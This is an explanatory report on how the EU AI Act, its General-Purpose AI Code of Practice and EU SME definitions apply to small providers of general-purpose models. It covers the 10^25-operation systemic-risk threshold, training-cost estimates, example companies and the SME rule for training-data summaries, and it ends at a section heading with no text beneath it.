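# How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice treat smaller providers of general-purpose AI models

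## The duties on model providers and the two ways of scaling them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build such products. Providers of these models have duties to regulators, business customers and the public, and providers of the most capable models have additional duties.

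Those suppliers range from some of the largest companies in the world to firms with a few dozen employees. EU lawmakers allowed for lighter duties when a supplier's model poses little risk or when the company is small. Risk-based proportionality scales a duty to how likely and how severe the harm from the model is, and size-based proportionality scales it to the company's staff, money and capacity. For most small companies, both approaches lead to the same result, because most of them make models of modest capability. The results differ when a small company trains a frontier model.

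### Models and their providers

Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be integrated into many downstream products. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, while ChatGPT, the chat service that OpenAI built on it, is an AI system. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

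Since generality is hard to measure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rough numerical test. According to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale.

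A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition sets no minimum size and covers individuals, public bodies and companies, whether or not they charge for the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, someone who further trains another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

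### The basic duties and the added ones

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, part of the consolidated text of the Act that the Commission keeps online:

- It must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, keep it current, and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises model providers.
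- It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders keep their works out of data mining.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template that the AI Office supplies.

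Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Much of Article 53 is record-keeping. Article 55 binds only providers of systemic-risk models and requires them to investigate their models and act on what they find. The *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk arises specifically from the advanced abilities of the strongest general-purpose models. It has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large, and it can spread widely through the products that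 other companies build on them. Providers must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Providers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

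### The compute presumption

The Article 55 duties apply only to companies whose models are classified as having systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model is classified this way if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

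Benchmarks are slow and open to dispute, so lawmakers added a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. A mid-2025 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in the systemic-risk class.

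The provider's size plays no part in this classification, since Article 51 contains no test of headcount, turnover or balance sheet. If a company with 40 employees and another with 40,000 each train a model using 3 × 10^25 operations, the presumption covers both models and both companies owe the full set of Article 55 duties. When the Commission classifies a model by decision, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which describe the model and its reach, such as its parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A provider can challenge the presumption under Article 52, but its argument must rest on the specific characteristics of the model, so the provider's small size is not a relevant argument.

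Money still matters indirectly, because a company that cannot pay for 10^25 operations of training compute will not reach the threshold. But this gives a small provider no legal protection once it has found the money or compute has become cheaper. The Commission can change the threshold where the state of the art calls for it, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and it describes the 10^25 figure as under review. Raising the figure would help small providers only by releasing every provider, large or small, whose models fall below the new threshold.

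The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as recruitment) to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for models.

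### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", for example, could require a week's work or a permanent department. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53 and suit any provider. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, though others may sign it.

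The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding. According to CSET, a signatory must always consider four risks before a major release: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber use; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks. It writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits set in advance. If any risk exceeds its limit, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before release. It records its general method in a safety framework and its findings for each model in a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. CSET judged these measures considerably more rigorous than the best industry practice of the time. If that was right, even the largest developers had to improve their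 practices in 2025, and a small developer would have had fewer people to do that work.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and much smaller developers such as the French start-up Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to CSET, Meta announced that it would not sign.

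Signing the Code gives a provider an easier way to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A provider that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and access to its models. The easier route may matter more to a company without a compliance department than to a large one, since following a ready-made method takes less expertise than devising and defending one. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office has promised some patience with those that cannot carry out every measure at once.

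The Code protects signatories less in law than in practice. Regulators do not have to presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Under Article 53(4), that "presumption of conformity" comes only with European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. CSET overstated the protection when it wrote that the Code offers one. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal implementing act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code that passes. A signatory can therefore offer its adherence as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office may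 still find the evidence insufficient. The same limit applies to any relief that the Code gives small signatories.

### Three texts on proportionality

Arguments about small model providers rely almost entirely on three passages in the Act. Two are paragraphs of Article 56, which governs how codes of practice are drawn up. The third is a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law.

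| Text | What it scales | Measured by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 56(2)(d) | How codes have signatories assess, manage and document systemic risk | Severity and probability of the risk | Binding, as an instruction about the content of codes |
| Article 56(5) | Performance indicators and reporting commitments in codes | Size and capacity of the participants | Binding, as an instruction about the content of codes |
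| Recital 109 | Compliance with the duties on model providers | Size of the provider, with simpler routes for SMEs | Not binding on its own |

Under Article 56(2)(d), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, are to aim for codes whose measures against systemic risk are proportionate to that risk. A provider with a more dangerous model is therefore expected to do more, regardless of the company's size.

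Article 56(5) takes signatories' size into account, but only for the indicators they use to show that a commitment is working and for their reports to the AI Office. On its wording, a small signatory could report less often or in less detail, but the paragraph does not permit it to test its model less thoroughly. Documentation is harder to place, because Article 56(2)(d) requires the documentation of risk management to match the risk, while Article 56(5) ties reporting to size. A Model Report is both a record of how the company assessed its risks and a report to the regulator, and the Act has no rule for deciding which paragraph governs when a small company writes one.

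Recital 109 is broader and softer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 109*, compliance should "take due account of the size of the provider" and allow simplified routes for SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises, which EU law defines by staff numbers and turnover or balance sheet) that do not impose "an excessive cost". These allowances do not affect copyright law. The recital also exempts people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific research purposes, though it encourages them to comply voluntarily.

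Whether recital 109 extends to the Article 55 duties is open to dispute. Read literally, its phrase "the obligations applicable to the providers of general-purpose AI models" would include them, because every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model. But recital 116 lists duties for providers of general-purpose models and duties for models presenting systemic risks as separate items, which would be unnecessary if the first always included the second. That favours reading recital 109 as excluding the Article 55 duties, although recitals are drafted too loosely for one comparison to settle the matter.

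Even on the broad reading, a small provider can cite recital 109 when an article leaves room for judgement but cannot use it to cancel a duty. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a recital creates no obligation by itself, though regulators and judges use it to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the provisions that follow it.

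Lawmakers gave size more force in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems than in its rules for model providers. Article 17(2), which is binding, makes the quality management system for high-risk systems "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", but requires providers in any event to respect the rigour and level of protection that the Act demands. The Digital Omnibus extended Article 17(2) to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME limits. Its only change to Articles 51 to 56 was the new procedure for assessing codes. The lack of a size rule there proves little by itself, since the amending law dealt mostly with high-risk systems, but it leaves small model providers without any equivalent of Article 17(2).

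The effect of recital 109 therefore depends on the wording of each duty. The training-data summary must be "sufficiently detailed", so a five-person company can argue that a short summary is enough, but it must still publish one. Model evaluation under Article 55 must reflect the state of the art, which does not vary with the provider's size.

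## Who counts as a small provider, and whether such companies train systemic-risk models

The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) is two decades older than the AI Act. The European Commission wrote it for policies such as state aid and research funding, and it classifies companies by their staff, sales and assets, not by their computing power or spending. A laboratory with 100 employees, hardly any sales and a billion euros in the bank can therefore be an SME, although a training run above the systemic-risk threshold would cost it only a few per cent of that money.

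### The SME test

The annex to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003), usually cited as Recommendation 2003/361/EC, defines SMEs. An SME must have fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. Turnover is what a company earns from sales in a year, excluding VAT, and the balance sheet total is the value of all its assets.

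A company must meet the staff limit but only one of the two financial limits, on turnover and assets. Article 2 of the annex joins the financial limits with an ambiguous "and/or", but the Commission explains in recital 4 that a company may exceed one of them and still qualify. It did not want to rely on turnover alone because trading companies naturally have higher turnover than manufacturers. A wholesaler with 200 staff, €80 million in turnover and €20 million in assets is an SME, and so is a factory with 200 staff, €30 million in turnover and €90 million in assets.

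The same structure defines two smaller classes within the SME category and a larger class, the small mid-cap, just above it:

| Class | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small enterprise | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized enterprise | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
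| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

In every row, a company has to meet the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

The staff count measures full-time work over a whole year, so someone hired in October counts as a quarter of a person, and part-time workers also count as fractions. Owner-managers count as well as employees, but apprentices and people on parental leave do not. Workers supplied by another firm count only if they are subordinate to the company and national law treats them as its employees. An AI laboratory that pays an outside firm to label its training data will usually leave those workers out of its total.

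#### Owners and investors

A company cannot always use only its own figures. The annex sorts companies by their ties to others because the Commission wanted to exclude businesses that look small but have the backing of a larger group.

An autonomous enterprise counts only its own staff, turnover and assets. If another enterprise holds between 25% and 50% of a company's capital or voting rights, the two are partners, and the company must add a matching share of its partner's figures to its own. If one company controls another, for example through a majority of the votes or the right to appoint most of the board, the two are linked, and each must add all of the other's figures.

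Suppose a cloud-computing company with 20,000 employees buys into a laboratory that has 100:

- With a 24% holding, the laboratory stays autonomous and reports 100 staff.
- With 30%, the two are partners. The laboratory adds 30% of 20,000 and reports 6,100.
- With 51% of the votes, they are linked, and the laboratory reports 20,100.

Buying a 25% stake instead of a 24% stake can therefore change whether the laboratory is an SME. Splitting the purchase between two subsidiaries of the same group does not avoid the threshold, because the annex requires the holdings of linked companies to be added together.

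Certain investors may hold 25% or more of a company without becoming partners, as long as they do not control it. The list includes venture capital companies, public investment corporations, universities, non-profit research centres and institutional investors. It also includes business angels, who regularly invest their own money in unlisted companies, provided that together they put less than €1.25 million into the same company. The Commission explains in recital 10 that such investors have a positive role in financing and creating businesses. A venture capital firm that owns 40% of a laboratory therefore adds nothing to the laboratory's figures. Chipmakers and cloud companies are not on the list, so a 40% stake held by one of them would normally count.

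A company also cannot be an SME, whatever its size, if public bodies control 25% or more of it, unless the public investor is on the list of exceptions. This could affect a national AI laboratory in which a ministry takes a large stake.

#### Two accounting periods

Under Article 4 of the annex, a growing company loses its status only after exceeding a limit for two accounting periods in a row. A laboratory with 150 staff in 2026, 300 in 2027 and 400 in 2028 is still an SME when it closes its 2027 accounts, but loses that status when it closes its 2028 accounts. A new company with no approved accounts estimates its figures in good faith.

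This rule prevents companies from gaining and losing benefits every time their staff numbers fluctuate. It also lets an AI company that doubles in size each year keep SME treatment for up to two years after it has stopped being small. Companies may declare their own status, though authorities can check it.

### Small mid-caps

A company that outgrew the SME limits used to face the same rules as a multinational. In May 2025 the Commission created an intermediate class, the small mid-cap, in Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099. Its limits, shown in the table above, are three times those for SMEs (European Commission, *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises*, 2025).

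The recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), state more clearly than the 2003 text that the financial limits exclude a company only if both its turnover and its balance sheet exceed them. The rules on staff, partner and linked companies, and the two accounting periods are nearly the same in both texts.

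Under the 2003 rules, a venture capital fund that holds most of the votes in a company is linked to it, and so are the other companies the fund controls. Under the 2025 rules, the fund and those companies do not count as linked if they keep separate accounts and the fund has planned in advance how it will sell its stake. The Commission also added private equity funds to the list of excepted investors and raised the limit for business angels to €5 million.

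Because of this difference, a company can count as a small mid-cap while having fewer employees than many SMEs. For example, a venture fund might hold 55% of the votes in a laboratory with 60 staff and little revenue, and also control other companies with 4,000 employees in total. The laboratory would fail the SME test because its headcount would include those employees and come to at least 4,060. The small mid-cap test would count only its own 60 staff if the fund meets the two conditions, so the laboratory would pass.

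### What the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act

Commission recommendations are not binding, and the original AI Act used the term SME without including it in its list of definitions. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, added two definitions to Article 3. Point (14a) defines an SME by reference to the 2003 Recommendation, and point (14b) defines a small mid-cap by reference to the 2025 one, so the figures are now part of a binding regulation.

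A 100-person subsidiary of a technology giant would have only a weak argument for calling itself an SME on its own accounts. The argument is that the Act's new point (14a) cites only Article 2 of the 2003 annex, and point (14b) cites only point 2 of the 2025 annex. Those passages set the limits, and the rules on partner and linked companies come after them. But the rules determine how to calculate the numbers that the limits apply to, so nobody can apply the limits properly without them. Recital 6 of the Omnibus also refers to the definitions in the annexes as a whole. A subsidiary that relied on this argument would be taking a considerable risk.

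The Act often refers to "SMEs, including start-ups". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act for small companies, notes that EU law has no single definition of a start-up. The mention of start-ups therefore seems to give no extra benefit to a young company that is too large to be an SME.

The European Commission argued in its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that compliance burdens SMEs and small mid-caps disproportionately. It estimated that the whole package would save about €297 million to €433 million, but that figure covers businesses and public administrations of every kind, so it doesn't show what a model provider would save. Lawmakers then added small mid-caps to several provisions that already favoured SMEs. Under the amended Article 11, for instance, both may use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk AI systems.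 The Code's Safety and Security chapter also mentions small mid-caps, in a recital on simplified compliance written a year before the Act defined the term.

Lawmakers are about to add a second, wider definition of small mid-caps to other EU laws. Negotiators agreed in June 2026 that it would cover companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and either up to €200 million in turnover or up to €172 million in assets, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms*. Parliament adopted the regulation on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, according to Radiocor's *Imprese*, and the Council still had to approve it formally. The new category will apply in laws including the General Data Protection Regulation and the rules on batteries and company prospectuses, but Paulic's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* does not list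 the AI Act among them.

Unless lawmakers change the AI Act too, its limit will stay at 750 staff. A company with 800 employees and €180 million in turnover would then be a small mid-cap under the data protection record-keeping rules but a large company under the AI Act's documentation rules. This mismatch will probably affect few model providers, since most have either well below 750 staff or far above 1,000.

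### A laboratory with 100 staff and a billion euros

Consider a laboratory that has 100 employees, €4 million a year in revenue from a pilot product and €1 billion in cash from investors. No investor holds 25% or more. The test runs as follows:

1. **Staff.** The laboratory has 100, and the limit is fewer than 250, so it passes.
2. **Turnover.** It has €4 million against a limit of €50 million, so it passes. Money from investors is not turnover, because the company did not earn it from sales.
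3. **Balance sheet.** Its assets are at least €1 billion, more than twenty times the limit of €43 million. It fails, but this makes no difference, because one financial limit is enough.
4. **Ownership.** It has no partners and no links, so it adds nothing to its own figures.

The laboratory is a medium-sized enterprise. With 45 staff it would be a small one, and with nine staff and revenue under €2 million it would be a microenterprise, even with its billion.

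Spending does not affect the result either. If the laboratory rents €300 million worth of computing in a year, the rent adds to its losses and reduces the cash on its balance sheet. It does not increase turnover or staff. A company that buys chips has more assets than one that rents them, but if its sales are low, it can own any quantity of chips and still stay under the turnover limit.

Sales growth would eventually move the laboratory out of the SME category. Once its turnover has exceeded €50 million for two years, its balance sheet cannot keep it there, and it becomes a small mid-cap. Above €150 million for two years, it becomes a large company. Reaching 250 staff, and then 750, would have the same effects. But an AI laboratory can spend years on research before it has much to sell, and it may train its most capable models in that period.

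This result conflicts with the Commission's purpose for the financial limits. In the recitals to its 2025 Recommendation, the Commission wrote that they serve to exclude companies with an "exceptionally high financial scale of operations" and "exceptionally high assets". Excluding a company only if it exceeds both limits makes sense for a retailer with thin margins or a factory with expensive machines. But when a company's main input is capital and its sales come much later, the asset limit has no effect in practice, because the company can stay under the turnover limit however large its assets are.

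The SME test still has some merit, because evaluations, risk assessments and reports all take people, and a company with 100 employees has fewer to spare than one with 10,000. Even a rich company needs time to hire experienced staff. A single definition across EU law also saves companies and authorities from working out a new one for each law, which was a main reason for the 2003 Recommendation. But a regulator can infer only something about a company's staff numbers from its SME status, and very little about what it can afford. A laboratory with a billion euros can pay outside specialists to test its model, while a company with the same number of staff and €5 million cannot. Article 56(5) of the AI Act refers to differences in "size and capacity", and the word "capacity" gives the AI Office some room to consider money as well as staff. Lawmakers in some American states chose revenue thresholds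 for their AI laws, but these also fail to reflect the wealth of a rich company with no sales.

### What 10^25 operations cost

The cost of reaching the systemic-risk threshold depends on how fast the chips are, how much of that speed the training run uses, and how much each chip costs per hour.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No run achieves this, because chips spend part of the time moving data to and from memory and to one another. With a utilisation of 40%, each chip does about 396 trillion useful operations per second. Then:

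10^25 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.53 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 7.0 million hours

That is seven million hours on a single chip, or 58 days on 5,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the cost is about $21 million. The table shows the cost under other assumptions.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $2 per hour | At $3 per hour | At $4 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.4 million | $19 million | $28 million | $37 million |
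| 40% | 7.0 million | $14 million | $21 million | $28 million |
| 50% | 5.6 million | $11 million | $17 million | $22 million |

The 40% is slightly optimistic, judging by figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in this format, and priced them at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. A common rule of thumb puts a model's training compute at six times the number of parameters active for each token (a token is a word or a piece of one) times the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek gave 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of what the chips could have done at peak speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take 8.5 million chip-hours, or about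 $25 million at $3 an hour.

These sums cover only the final run. A company also pays for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, and DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million left out earlier research. If a company uses five chip-hours on experiments for each one in the final run, the total at $3 an hour is about $126 million. The five-to-one ratio is a guess, and a company that uses published methods may need much less.

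An ordinary small business could not come close to affording 10^25 operations, but a well-funded laboratory could. The imaginary laboratory with €1 billion could pay for the final run more than forty times. Even an SME within both financial limits, with €50 million in sales and €43 million in assets, might be able to pay $21 million for one run, but could hardly pay for all the work leading up to it as well. Newer chips also do more operations per dollar. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the cost of the final run would fall from $21 million to about $7 million in three years.

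### Small companies near the threshold

At least two companies appear to have been within the SME staff limit when they trained models at or above 10^25 operations.

Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, announced in November 2023 that it had trained its Inflection-2 model on 5,000 H100 chips with about 10^25 operations. It had raised $1.3 billion that June from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its main product was a free chatbot, and press reports put its staff at about 70 in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of them. It would thus have met the staff and turnover limits, provided no corporate investor held 25%. The example is weaker because "about 10^25" may have been just above or just below the threshold, and because the AI Act was not yet in force.

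The French company Mistral AI is the better example because it is in the EU and still releases models. The Future of Life Institute's guide lists Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, among the models above 10^25 operations. The listing relies on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute used to train AI models, not on a Commission decision. Press reports from that summer put Mistral's staff at well under 100. The company had just raised about €600 million, far more than the €43 million balance-sheet limit, but it was only a year old and had modest sales, so it would have been an SME under the turnover limit.

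Mistral has since grown. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, which took a stake of about 11%. Because the stake is below 25%, ASML's tens of thousands of employees do not count towards Mistral's staff, but by then Mistral had several hundred employees of its own. Its status today depends on its accounts for the last two years. Its chief executive said in early 2026 that he expected revenue to pass €1 billion that year. If it does, and stays at that level for a second year, Mistral will also leave the small mid-cap class. Mistral was therefore an SME with a model presumed to carry systemic risk only briefly, and that period was over, or nearly over, before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026.

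DeepSeek came close to the threshold at much lower cost. Its V3 model used about a third of 10^25 operations, and the Future of Life Institute's guide lists it among the models that would probably not carry systemic risk. According to news reports in early 2025, the company had fewer than 200 staff. Even at that size, it might not count as an SME, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer. Under the 2003 rules, two companies controlled by the same person count as linked only if they work in the same market or in markets directly upstream or downstream of each other. A hedge fund and an AI developer normally do not, but High-Flyer built computing clusters that DeepSeek used, so a regulator could argue that the fund was a supplier. If that argument succeeded, DeepSeek would have to add High-Flyer's staff and turnover to its own.

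Other companies have the money but, as far as their public statements show, have not put a model on the market. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024. With nine employees and no revenue, it would have met the limits for a microenterprise. It raised another $2 billion in 2025. Its founders said at the outset that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. The AI Act's duties on model providers do not apply to the company until it places a model on the EU market. Reflection AI, an American start-up with about 60 staff, raised $2 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $8 billion to train frontier models and publish their weights. The investors in that round together bought about a quarter of the company, so probably none of them reached 25% through it. High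 valuations let AI companies raise very large sums and still count as autonomous under the test.

Each of these companies had few staff and either hundreds of millions of dollars or a wealthy backer. At least for now, a small provider of a systemic-risk model is likely to be short of people but not of money. The exact status of any one company is uncertain, because the staff figures come from press reports and the compute figures are partly estimates, but the combination of few staff and ample funding is well documented.

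### How many models and how many providers

Epoch AI counted 15 models above the threshold worldwide in February 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide, and reported more than 30 that June. Some of the increase may come from better information about older models, because many developers do not publish their training compute. Both counts are well over a year old, and the total has almost certainly risen since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

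The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that "only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They argued that, under the Act's definition, a systemic risk is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold of 10^25 operations captured roughly that group when the Act passed, but they warned that it might soon capture many others, citing estimates of hundreds of models within a few years.

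The gap between the two figures is smaller than it appears, because one counts models and the other counts providers. Google alone has released several models above the threshold, and 100 models from 12 companies would fit the chairs' assumption. The five examples in the Future of Life Institute's guide, however, come from five different developers: OpenAI, Google, Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco and the Chinese company ByteDance. With 15 models in total at the time, the number of providers was probably already near the upper end of the chairs' range or could soon reach it. Not all of these providers sell their models in the EU, so the AI Office has fewer to supervise.

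The cost estimate suggests that there will be more providers in the future. Each year more companies will be able to afford a training run that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations. OpenAI had already passed that scale with GPT-4 in 2023, so a company that first reaches it in 2026 will be behind the frontier. These newcomers are therefore not the companies that the chairs had in mind, and they are more likely to include small companies than the developers of the most advanced models are.

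The chairs asked the Commission to address this by changing who is covered, for example by raising the threshold, measuring capability as well as compute, and setting up a fast procedure for providers to contest the presumption. They also wanted the Commission to state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. The Commission had not raised the threshold by the time enforcement began. If it does so later, most small companies will drop out of the systemic-risk class again, and only those working at the frontier will remain. Otherwise, small providers will have to follow a chapter written for a handful of the most advanced developers.

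## Lighter duties for small providers of ordinary models

A small provider whose model stays below the systemic-risk threshold has only the four duties in Article 53: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. The European Commission requires less of SMEs in one part of the public summary, and the Code of Practice takes size into account in one part of the copyright policy. The two documentation duties are the same regardless of company size.

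### The public summary of training content

The European Commission published the template for the summary in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Every provider must use it, whether or not it has signed the Code. The summary is mainly meant to help people find out whether their work or personal data went into a model and enforce their rights.

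The template is about six pages long. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and its model and gives the amount of training data in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The second part covers the sources of the data, and the third covers the provider's measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

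The level of detail depends on where the data came from. If the provider licensed data from rightsholders, it only has to say so and name the type of data, such as text or images. If it used datasets that anyone can download, it must name and link to each one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used to train the model. If it collected its own data from the web, it must name its crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), describe how they behave, and list the websites that supplied the most content.

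This list of websites is the only part of the template with a special rule for SMEs. Other providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. An SME need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A domain such as example.com counts once, however many pages the crawler copied.

Suppose a large company and an SME each scrape 200,000 domains. The large company must list 10% of them (20,000). The SME must list 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower. Since 5% would be 10,000, it lists 1,000 (0.5% of the domains it scraped).

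| Domains scraped | Other providers list | SMEs list |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 million | 500,000 | 1,000 |

If an SME crawls fewer than 20,000 domains, it lists 5% of them, half as many as a larger company would. For bigger crawls, it lists 1,000.

#### What the rule saves

The Commission says the SME rule is meant to keep the burden on small companies proportionate, in line with recital 109. But the rule saves less work than it appears to. To find its top 1,000 domains, the company must still measure how much content it took from each of the 200,000. It can then export 20,000 names as easily as 1,000, and the Commission accepts a downloadable file.

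A careful company will want to check the list before publishing it, in case it includes a pirate site or a source the company had promised to avoid. At one minute per domain, checking 1,000 names takes about 17 hours and checking 20,000 takes 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A shorter list also reveals less to competitors about how the company chose its data, and gives fewer rightsholders a reason to complain. These benefits may matter more to a small company than the saving in clerical work.

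The owners of the other 19,000 domains are worse off, because a large company would have listed their domains and the SME does not. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. A small company that follows the recommendation might spend some of the time it saved on answering requests.

The rule is also unclear for companies that train on several types of data. The Commission asks for the 10% list to be representative across text, images, audio and video, but it did not repeat this in the sentence on SMEs. Video files are far larger than text files, so an SME that ranked all its sources together by file size could fill most of its 1,000 places with video sites and list few writers or newspapers.

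Many small companies will not need the rule because they do not run crawlers. They download web data that others have collected, such as the snapshots published by the non-profit Common Crawl. The Commission treats these as public datasets, so a provider of any size names and links to the dataset and does not have to list the domains inside it.

For companies that crawl the web, the SME rule has a firmer legal basis than most other allowances for size. Recital 109 is only an aid to interpretation, but Article 53 itself requires providers to follow the AI Office's template. An SME that lists its top 1,000 domains can therefore cite the template as the format the law requires.

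#### The condition in the January 2025 draft

The AI Office first showed the SME rule to the working group on copyright on 17 January 2025. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (European AI Office, 2025), already gave the figures of 5% and 1,000 domains, but applied the rule "unless the model is with systemic risks". An SME with a systemic-risk model would therefore have had to list the top 10%, like other providers.

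The Commission dropped this condition from the final template, so the rule for SMEs has no exception. The Commission also states the rule without an exception in its FAQ, although it confirms there that providers of systemic-risk models must publish a summary. A laboratory with 100 staff, low sales and a frontier model can therefore list only 1,000 domains, even if it scraped millions.

The Commission did not explain the change in its notice. One argument for it is that the summary serves copyright and data protection, while systemic risk concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which publishing 19,000 more domain names would do little to prevent. The summary is also an Article 53 duty, which applies to providers of every general-purpose model, so recital 109 clearly covers it. The argument against the change is that companies with the largest models usually scrape the most,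 so the cap of 1,000 domains hides the largest share of their sources, and they may well have the money to publish a longer list.

#### Few summaries so far

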